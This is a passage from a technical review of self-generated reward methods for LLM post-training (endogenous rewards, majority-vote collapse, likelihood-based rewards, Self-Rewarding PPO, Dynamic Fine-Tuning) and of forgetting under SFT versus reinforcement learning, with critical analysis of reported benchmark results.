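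$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

If $Q$ is the model's logits, each term is the log-probability of a token, and the whole expression is the SFT objective. Logits that maximise the likelihood therefore also solve the inverse problem. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence and notes that the reward is unique only up to potential-based shaping.

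Since a logit is a log-probability plus a value, the reward for one token is

$$\log q(y_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

Summing the endogenous reward over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\log q(y \mid x) + V(x)$. Since $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, this sum ranks complete responses to the same prompt exactly as their log-probability does. The derivation also splits the total among tokens, but the split is partly arbitrary because SFT does not determine the values.

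The log-probability equals the log-ratio against a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, minus a fixed amount per token (about 12 for a vocabulary of 150,000). It therefore tends to penalise length, whereas the log-ratio between $q$ and $p$ tends to reward it.

In the three-response example, with anchor $q$ and β = 1, the optimal policy is proportional to $q^2$ and gives A, B and C probabilities of 26%, 26% and 47%, compared with 14%, 23% and 63% under the log-ratio. The endogenous reward treats A and B alike, although fine-tuning made A less likely. But it handles rare responses well, and response D, with a probability of one in ten thousand, gets almost no probability under the optimal policy.

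### The claimed improvement over imitation

Li and colleagues prove a bound that seems to favour reinforcement learning on this reward over using the original model. Each of the $H$ tokens in a response earns a true reward between 0 and 1, and the expert is optimal for that reward plus an entropy bonus. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all states and tokens, between the expert's log-probability and the model's. Up to constants, the model falls short of the expert by at most $H^2\varepsilon$, while a policy that perfectly maximises the endogenous reward falls short by at most $H\varepsilon$. For 500 tokens and a gap of 0.0001, the constants in the proof give bounds of 17.7 and 0.1, out of a maximum reward of 500.

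The theorem compares two upper limits, so it doesn't show that the trained policy is better. The difference also depends on how the true reward is scaled. If a whole response earns a single score between 0 and 1, as a mathematical answer usually does, a standard argument shows that the imitator's shortfall is at most about $H\varepsilon/2$, and the advantage disappears. Also, $\varepsilon$ covers tokens that nobody would write. If the expert gives some absurd token a probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million, $\varepsilon$ is at least 6.9. Both limits then exceed the highest possible reward, which makes them uninformative.

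The assumption about the expert matters most, because it implies that a more probable response is a better one. Suppose experts answer a question correctly 99% of the time, in 1,000 equally common phrasings, and write "I don't know" the other 1%. Each correct phrasing has a log-probability of −6.9 and "I don't know" has −4.6, so a policy that maximises the reward always answers "I don't know". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal demonstrations among the method's assumptions, but even excellent demonstrations can violate the assumption that more probable responses are better.

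Li and colleagues also show that a second round brings nothing, because the trained policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

### Experiments with the endogenous reward

RM-Bench tests whether a reward picks the better of two responses. The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. The endogenous reward was strong on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but near chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%), and it scored 49.4% on the hardest pairs.

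Li and colleagues computed this score with a weighted sum, where the theory uses a plain one. They multiplied each token's reward by a weight that starts at 1, shrinks by 7% per token and stops falling at 0.03. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens count about as much as the other 451 together. With these weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score depends on quantities that training leaves undetermined. They used different weights on other benchmarks. Without a comparison against the plain log-probability, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the weighting.

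They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the model to supply the reward. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their example, the original model drifted into Python code and nonsense, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution, so the gain may come largely from cleaner output. Qwen models are also an easy test for a reward signal. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, cite earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not.

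Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried the log-probability reward on writing and found that it drove the model towards predictable, formulaic text. They call this *triviality bias*. Without a KL or entropy term, the best policy for a single token always picks the most probable one. Their remedy brings the base model back, with a reward per token of

$$\log q + k\,(1-q)^{\lambda} \log \frac{q}{p}$$

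Here $k$ and λ are constants. The factor $(1-q)^\lambda$ removes most of the correction for tokens that are already near certain. The writing runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the mathematics runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Math.

| | LongBench-Write | WritingBench, average | Mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 57.7 | 19.1 |
| SFT | 83.1 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| SFT, then log-probability | 84.5 | 70.0 | 48.9 |
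| SFT, then corrected reward | 86.3 | 71.5 | 50.2 |

Adding the log-ratio raised scores by one to two points. The method also includes a reference text in each group of responses it compares, so part of its gain over SFT may come from demonstrations not used in SFT.

### Confidence and agreement

Most rewards of this kind use the probabilities of the policy being trained, which change with every update. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards on mathematics in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* *Entropy* here is the average negative log-probability, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few options.

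| Reward | What it measures | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the next-token distribution | Slow decline |
| Token entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Log-probability of the response divided by its length | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
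| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among several samples, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |

Rewarding average log-probability favours repetition. If a 100-token response averages −0.5 per token, adding 100 repetitive tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.26. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours brevity, because each extra token can only lower that probability.

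*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that low entropy is a useful reward only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems at hand. A majority vote has similar requirements and also needs final answers that a program can compare, which excludes most open-ended writing.

### Why these rewards sharpen the initial distribution

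He and colleagues prove their main theorem for majority voting. Let $P_k$ be the total probability, after round $k$, of all responses that end in the majority answer. Those responses get a reward of 1 and the others 0. If each round reaches the KL-regularised optimum, with the previous policy as the anchor, the odds of the majority answer grow by a constant factor:

$$\frac{P_{k+1}}{1-P_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{P_k}{1-P_k}$$

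With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. In the limit it has all the probability, and the solutions that lead to it keep their relative probabilities. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update moves at least a fixed fraction of the way to its optimum.

In a test on four problems with 1,024 samples each, the most common answer initially had 7% to 15% of the votes. After 50 steps, it had at least 98.5% on all four. For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty. Their claim that all such methods converge to a sharpened version of the initial model is therefore partly empirical.

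Whether this training improves accuracy depends on how often the model's favoured answer is right. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 70%. Training raises accuracy from 70% to 100% on problems where that answer is correct, and lowers it from 30% to zero on problems where it is wrong.

| Problems where the favoured answer is right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
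|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% |

The reward rises to 1 in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell whether the model improved. As the information argument implies, the votes cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward, its top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. But training on one problem also affects others. After training on six problems whose best-scoring response was usually wrong, the model still learned to solve two problems outside the training set.

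Such transfer can raise a model's accuracy above the ceiling in the table. After training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% right with a single attempt, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the original model. Some majority answers must have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The difference is only about five problems, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain.

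### The rise and the collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model did at least as well as one trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the share of responses that agreed with the majority kept rising. With the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

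Using more samples per problem for the majority vote made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass with 8. More samples identify the majority answer more reliably, so training also pushes the model towards it more consistently. Reusing old responses for many small updates led to collapse within 20 steps.

A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, but this is a weak test of the penalty because its coefficient was 0.005. At that value, even a penalty toward a fixed reference model lets the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

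He and colleagues conclude that every model eventually collapses and that settings only affect when. Their own results include exceptions. Training with self-certainty stayed stable in several runs, though with little improvement, and more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout training for a Qwen model already fine-tuned on long solutions. Long training on many problems usually causes collapse, but probably not always.

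### Why small datasets are safer

He et al. trained every run for 600 steps and varied only the number of training problems. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the run with 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the run with 512.

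They also chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and scores on two other benchmarks still went up. Correct majority answers can't explain that gain. The model may have learned to present its answers in the right format, which earlier work credits for much of the early improvement from such rewards.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size with a simple model. Each problem has two answers and three votes, and different problems favour different answers. Part of the network belongs to each problem alone, and part of it is common to all, such as a general bias towards one answer. Majority voting pushes a problem towards its leading answer with an average strength of

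$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$, in this formula only, is the probability of the first answer. Take two problems at 60% and 40%. Their pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so the common part doesn't move. Now suppose that noise shifts both towards the first answer, to 65% and 45%. The pushes become 0.068 and −0.025, and the net effect strengthens the shift. With confident problems at 90% and 10%, a similar shift to about 92% and 12.5% gives 0.062 and −0.082, which reverses it. The boundary between the two cases is at 79%.

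Training is then a race. Each problem has to become confident before the common bias grows large enough to flip it. With $N$ problems, each one gets only a $1/N$ share of the updates, but the common part learns from all of them at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. In simulations the bias won above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(0.096/F(p)\big)}$$

where λ measures how strongly the common part affects each answer. If every problem starts with 62% on its leading answer, the limit is about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 125 for λ = 0.2. Above it, all problems end up with the same answer.

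Ding also trained a small Transformer. Removing the common direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory's numerical predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The theory plausibly explains the threshold between 128 and 512 problems, but nobody has measured λ in a large language model.

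### Collapse as a diagnostic

He et al. define the *model collapse step* as the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that reached this step later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

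A developer could use the test to choose a base model before paying for a full run. With settings that speed up the collapse, testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full runs. As He et al. define it, the test requires correct answers to check whether rewards are right, although they say it needs none. A developer without answers would need a substitute, such as the step at which nearly all votes agree.

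The correlation is also based on only seven models. Their collapse steps fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between a weak group and a strong one.

### The probability of a reference answer

If the dataset has a reference answer $a^*$ for each prompt, the reward can be the probability, or log probability, that the policy gives to $a^*$ after writing out its reasoning $z$. This is a more useful measure than the model's confidence. It doesn't require a program to check answers, so it also works for proofs and long explanations.

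*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared using the probability $\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$ as the reward with using its logarithm. The probability equals the expected score from sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. For long answers it is practically zero. If reasoning raises the average probability per token of a 200-token answer from 0.60 to 0.65, the probability reward rises from about $4 \times 10^{-45}$ to $4 \times 10^{-38}$, and the policy learns nothing. The log-probability rises from −102 to −86, which gives the policy a clear signal.

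The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. MATH has short answers and NuminaProof has long proofs. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average probability of one half per token.

| | Correct or not | Probability | Log-probability | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy with the most likely tokens | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 18.3% |
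| MATH, accuracy with sampled tokens | 55.4% | 53.3% | 44.2% | 12.0% |
| MATH, perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| NuminaProof, perplexity | – | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| NuminaProof, length of reasoning in tokens | – | 225 | 5 | 5 |

On short answers, all three rewards gave similar accuracy when the model picked its most likely tokens. With sampling, the log-probability reward did clearly worse. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer and sometimes samples a wrong one. SFT's low accuracy is not a fair comparison, because SFT trained the model to answer without reasoning.

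On proofs, only the log-probability reward improved the model, and it did only as well as SFT. The reward's gradient has one part that reinforces reasoning that made the reference answer more likely, and another that raises the probability of the answer directly, as SFT does. At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to come with higher rewards, so the model stopped reasoning and only the SFT part remained. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning but lowered performance. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a related reward eventually beat SFT on long answers, with about ten times as much training. For now, log-probability is the safer choice when answers vary in length, and plain probability is better for short answers that the model will sample.

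### Another model's probabilities

Gorbett and Shirazi replace the policy's own confidence with the opinion of a second model, which they call the verifier. Their reward, named *cross-model entropy*, is the verifier's log-probability for each token of the response. If the two models split text into different tokens, the method divides the verifier's log-probabilities among the policy's tokens by the number of characters they share. For whole responses and a verifier $m$, the expected reward is

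$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log m(y \mid x)\right] = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, m)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The second term alone would be on-policy distillation towards the verifier. The first adds a push towards low entropy, so the unregularised optimum is the single response that the verifier finds most probable. This is the endogenous reward again, with a different model supplying the probabilities.

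The experiments used 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, no preference labels, and policies with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two language models judged the results. Each trained policy beat the model it started from, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%. Gorbett and Shirazi say that their method matched DPO on OLMo-1B, but their policy won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO model, compared with 40.8% for the SFT model it started from.

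Training Qwen2.5-0.5B with a random-weight verifier, as a control, gave a 55.8% win rate over the starting model. Trained verifiers gave between 59.2% and 70.0%, and larger ones generally did better, so most of the gain depends on what the verifier has learned. A second control, which rewarded the policy's own low entropy, gave 58.0%, barely more than the random verifier.

A fluent but false answer can still score well. When asked for the capital of Australia, one trained model correctly named Canberra, but then called it the country's largest city and placed it on the northern coast. The untrained version stopped after the correct answer. The published settings include no KL penalty, and the runs lasted only one pass through the data, so it is unclear how far a policy would shift toward the verifier's biases with longer training.

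### Asking the model for a grade

A model can also grade its own answers in words. The developer shows it a response with a grading prompt and uses the verdict as the reward, which therefore depends on the model's judgement of the content rather than the probability of the text. In tests by He and colleagues on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, self-grading worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. The policy began to exploit the grader around step 200, but the grades then became more accurate again and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two grading prompts, while the base model learned with only one of them. The prompt's wording also affected accuracy on RM-Bench, where Li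 and colleagues got 64.6% from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when they asked whether a response was good, and 44.2% when they asked for a score from 1 to 10.

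## Evidence on data efficiency against supervised fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues designed Self-Rewarding PPO mainly for developers with few good demonstrations, and they list data efficiency among its advantages over SFT. The term can mean three different things:

- The method reaches the same score with fewer demonstrations. Testing this means training on several amounts of data and comparing the curves.
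- It reaches a better score with the same demonstrations. One dataset is enough for this test, as long as both methods get equally careful tuning.
- It improves by using prompts without answers. SFT can't use such prompts directly, so a method that can has more data to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues always gave PPO extra prompts without demonstrated answers, so their results combine any gain from using the same demonstrations better with any gain from the extra prompts. They did not test whether the method needs fewer demonstrations than supervised fine-tuning.

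### Results for Self-Rewarding PPO

In the main setup, SFT used the 326,000 demonstrations of Tulu-v2-mix, and PPO then used prompts from UltraFeedback without their answers. Zhang and colleagues call this *minimum overlap* because the two sets of prompts have little in common. They tested the models on instruction following (IFEval), conversation (AlpacaEval), school mathematics (GSM8k) and four-option graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The loose version of IFEval does not penalize extras such as an opening line. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B in percent.

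| | Base | SFT, 2 passes | SFT, 6 passes | SPIN | Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 30.58 | 42.45 | 39.21 | 45.08 | 47.60 |
| IFEval, strict | 29.38 | 40.53 | 35.49 | 38.73 | 41.37 |
| GSM8k | 37.30 | 46.47 | 29.04 | 42.99 | 46.93 |
| GPQA, with reasoning | 12.50 | 23.88 | 16.74 | 19.87 | 24.33 |
| GPQA, direct answer | 27.23 | 26.34 | 29.46 | 26.56 | 26.56 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 0.07 | 8.95 | 9.75 | 5.81 | 12.47 |
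| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.12 | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 13.23 |
| Average of the four benchmarks | 21.81 | 29.96 | 24.22 | 28.29 | 32.43 |

Longer SFT lowered the GSM8k score by 17 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. SPIN ran for one round and scored below SFT, although they write that it improved on SFT.

The Llama 3 8B run used PPO instead of SPIN, with a public reward model trained on preference labels. No GPQA or AlpacaEval scores are reported for that run.

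| | Base | SFT, 2 passes | SFT, 6 passes | PPO, preference reward | Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 28.30 | 28.42 | 34.77 | 31.06 | 41.49 |
| IFEval, strict | 26.85 | 28.30 | 32.13 | 30.22 | 37.41 |
| GPQA, with reasoning | 12.95 | 25.67 | 16.74 | – | 18.30 |
| GPQA, direct answer | 27.23 | 29.69 | 32.14 | – | 30.13 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 0.23 | 9.48 | 10.41 | – | 11.86 |
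| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.25 | 4.97 | 5.34 | – | 7.95 |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method beats SFT on every benchmark, but the GPQA score with reasoning fell from 25.67 to 18.30. Scores well below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, often mean that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the response. The drop may therefore reflect a change in response format more than a loss of knowledge.

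In two further setups, the SFT data included some of the prompts that PPO would use. For *medium overlap*, a second stage of SFT added the 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-4 answers. For *diminished overlap*, Zhang and colleagues trained on those 9,000 examples and 40,000 more from Tulu-v2-mix. The number of passes in the table apparently refers to this second stage.

| Overlap | Model | SFT passes | Average, SFT | Average, PPO | GSM8k, SFT | GSM8k, PPO |
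|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Mistral | 2 | 29.96 | 32.43 | 46.47 | 46.93 |
| Medium | Mistral | 10 | 30.36 | 33.33 | 35.18 | 41.39 |
| Medium | Llama | 10 | 30.46 | 35.79 | 47.31 | 53.22 |
| Diminished | Mistral | 8 | 26.37 | 28.26 | 27.52 | 30.55 |

Zhang and colleagues report that Mistral gained 4.06 points on GSM8k with medium overlap, but the gain calculated from their scores is 6.21 points. They also say that PPO recovered the model's mathematical ability, but it recovered about half of what the model lost in the second stage of SFT, before which it had scored 46.47.

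### Problems with the comparison

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and several of the gains are tiny. Mistral's GSM8k score rose from 46.47 to 46.93, which is six more correct answers out of 1,319. Its strict IFEval gain is seven more instructions followed out of 834. The standard error of a single GSM8k score near 47% is about 1.4 points, excluding variation between training runs.

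AlpacaEval accounts for more than 60% of Mistral's average gain in the main setup, mostly because of the plain win rate, which favours long answers. Counting only the length-corrected rate reduces the average gain from 2.5 points to 1.8. Length seems to matter even more with medium overlap, where the plain win rate rose by 5 points for Mistral and 9 for Llama, while the length-corrected rate fell slightly for both.

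The SFT models are also weaker baselines than they should be. On 326,000 demonstrations, SFT raised Llama's loose IFEval score from 28.30 to 28.42, which is one more instruction out of 834. The same data raised Mistral's score by 12 points, so the settings for Llama were probably poor. With diminished overlap, SFT averaged 26.37, below the 29.96 of the simpler two-pass recipe, and Self-Rewarding PPO raised that model only to 28.26. A developer would have done better to stop after the first stage of SFT and skip PPO. Zhang and colleagues warn that long SFT causes overfitting, yet they ran eight or ten passes in these setups.

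The effect of overlap is also unclear, because the quality of the demonstrations and the number of passes changed along with it. Mistral's average gain was 2.5 points with minimum overlap, 3.0 with medium and 1.9 with diminished.

PPO with the preference-trained reward used the same policy learning rate as the log-ratio runs, but it made two passes over the prompts, while Self-Rewarding PPO made three. A different reward has a different scale and may need larger steps, so the small gain from the preference-trained reward is weak evidence about preference labels.

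The best evidence for the method is Llama's improvement in instruction following. In the main setup the loose score rose by 13 points and the strict score by 9, and both rose about as much with medium overlap. These gains far exceed the test's sampling error. But four more passes of SFT produced about half of the loose gain without any new prompts, and nobody knows how much a well-tuned SFT run would have achieved.

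*Beyond Imitation* reports that a related method also improves on SFT. The method uses reinforcement learning to optimise token rewards that measure what the model gained during SFT relative to a baseline. This result makes it more plausible that a reward taken from SFT can help, but it doesn't correct the comparison in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

A much cheaper method changes only the SFT loss. In *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, the model's own probability for each token of a demonstration multiplies that token's loss:

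$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here sg marks a factor that training treats as a constant. The method needs no sampling, reward or second model, and requires changing one line of code.

Wu and colleagues derive their method by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own responses. In this form, a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and its gradient is divided by its probability. They argue that this division makes updates too large when the demonstration is unlikely, so they multiply the gradient by the probability to cancel the division.

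The derivation is correct, but it doesn't explain much. SFT never samples these responses. In the rewritten average, the huge weight on an unlikely demonstration exactly offsets the tiny chance of sampling it. The effect on a single token is easier to see from how strongly each loss pushes up the token's logit:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|
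| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT updates the model most strongly on tokens it gives low probability, while DFT gives those tokens almost no weight. DFT's weighting should help when the low-probability tokens are noise or arbitrary wording, and hurt when they carry new information.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The scores are average accuracies on five benchmarks.

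| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

These are large improvements from the same demonstrations with no extra prompts. DFT also beat SFT at each of four learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the smaller Qwen model, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On code generation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 62.2% of HumanEval before training. After training on 10,000 UltraFeedback responses, it solved 67.7% with DFT and 54.9% with SFT.

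Part of the gain in mathematics probably comes from sharpening. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, where a model often picks low-probability tokens. Any method that raises the probability of the model's most likely tokens does better in such a test, even if the most likely answer stays the same. After DFT, more tokens had probabilities near zero or near one. A test that always takes the most likely token would show how much of the improvement remains.

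On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. If the model gives the right fact a probability of 1%, DFT's update toward that fact is a hundredth the size of SFT's. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend plain SFT for teaching facts.

Wu and colleagues also used DFT to train the smaller Qwen model on correct answers it had generated before training began. DFT averaged 35.43, compared with 32.00 for GRPO and 28.66 for PPO. Identifying the correct responses requires reference answers, but the result shows that DFT can compete with on-policy methods while training on a fixed dataset. Differences of about a point don't mean much here, because Wu and colleagues report both 31.58 and 30.67 for what appears to be the same DFT setup.

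Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared DFT with the log-ratio reward. DFT takes about as much compute as SFT, so any attempt to justify the PPO stage should include DFT as a baseline.

### Experiments with different numbers of demonstrations

Watson and colleagues report the only results for the log-ratio reward with very few demonstrations, and their experiments used simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues varied their SFT data only by adding second stages with different kinds of examples, so their results don't show how performance changes with the amount of data.

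The training curves of Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring data efficiency, because each step of SFT or DFT uses 256 new demonstrations. On most of the mathematics benchmarks, DFT peaked within 120 steps, or about 31,000 demonstrations. It needed only 10 to 20 steps, or 2,560 to 5,120 demonstrations, to pass SFT's best score. Taken literally, that is at most about a twentieth of the full set of 100,000. But SFT improved this model by only two points overall, so its best score was easy to beat, and SFT might have reached that score early too. Such a fast rise also suggests that the model was mostly learning to use abilities it already had.

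Better demonstrations can reduce the number of training examples needed by more than a better loss does. Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model on about 45,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. After three passes, plain SFT averaged 29.16, compared with 18.01 after training on the 100,000 original solutions. DFT reached 38.19 when trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. These solutions were probably much longer than the originals, so counting demonstrations underestimates how much text the model saw.

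Wulfmeier and colleagues varied dataset size and model size in their study of IQLearn, which adds a value term to the SFT loss. They also repeated their main comparisons with three random seeds, which makes their small gains over SFT more trustworthy than single runs would. Because these experiments concern IQLearn's loss, we can't infer from them how many demonstrations the log-ratio between $q$ and $p$ needs.

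The largest reported gain in data efficiency comes from agents in simple grid worlds. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write a reward function as code from a few demonstrations, then trains an agent on it. With 8 demonstrations per task, a single agent trained on many tasks succeeded 92% of the time. GAIL, the adversarial method, reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task and was close to zero on most tasks with 8. Training on the true reward gave 95%. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained to imitate the 8 demonstrations directly. A grid-world goal such as "open the red door" is far easier to write as a short program than the qualities of a good essay.

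With a fixed number of demonstrations, a learned reward can beat SFT by a wide margin when the model can practise in an environment. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a language model to act in a text-based simulator of household tasks. With the same 10,000 demonstrations, the model succeeded 63.4% of the time after SFT and 86.6% after two rounds of inverse reinforcement learning, close to the expert's 91.0%. In the simulator, the model sees the results of its actions, which it can't learn from the demonstrations alone. A chat model that generates answers to UltraFeedback prompts doesn't get this kind of feedback from an environment.

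*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses an idealised model of step-by-step reasoning in which the shortfall of SFT is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of expert examples. Halving the shortfall then takes four times as many demonstrations, and reducing it by 10% takes about 23% more. If real models behave similarly, a modest improvement in score could require many more demonstrations when SFT is already close to its limit.

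Results also depend on how many times the model trains on each demonstration. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating a smaller set for more passes can give a higher score on MATH-500 right after SFT, but models trained this way gained less from later reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The SFT checkpoint with the best benchmark score may therefore not be the best starting point for Self-Rewarding PPO, where the checkpoint also determines the reward.

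### Forgetting under SFT and on-policy training

A method that learns more from its demonstrations can still leave the model worse overall if it destroys older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much of this loss, called *catastrophic forgetting*, occurs under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest for mathematics.

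Forgetting depended on how far the fine-tuned model $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, measured on prompts from the new task. The best predictor was the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for small image classifiers and 71% for the language models. Changes in weights or internal activations were much weaker predictors.

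An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to move less. Suppose a model writes a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two different correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Discarding its wrong answers gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the KL divergence from this new policy to the old one is 0.69. No other policy that is always correct is closer. If every demonstration uses the less likely correct answer, SFT moves all the probability there, and the divergence is 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove under idealised conditions that reinforcement learning ends up at the closest correct policy. (The theorem uses the divergence from the new policy to the old one, although the other direction predicted forgetting slightly better.)

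The advantage therefore isn't specific to reinforcement learning. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the labels that change the model as little as possible, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, which suggests that the on-policy data limited forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct responses that the model generated once, before training, still caused forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass reduced it substantially. A ten times smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting, but SFT on the model's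 own responses then fell short of the target score, even with more passes.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge this explanation. They reran experiments from *Retaining by Doing* and from the 2026 study of self-distillation with three seeds, and lowered both the batch size and the learning rate so that the model took more but smaller steps in the same two passes. This SFT run scored 1.03 points below the best run on tool use but retained 9.27 points more on older benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, a gentler SFT run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

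When Joshi and colleagues chose settings by the sum of the new-task score and the average score on older tasks, SFT was competitive with self-distillation, so much of the earlier gap came from choosing SFT settings by the new task alone. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting when they chose settings only by the new task. Small differences on the tool-use test are unreliable because it has only 97 examples, which they used both to choose settings and to report results.

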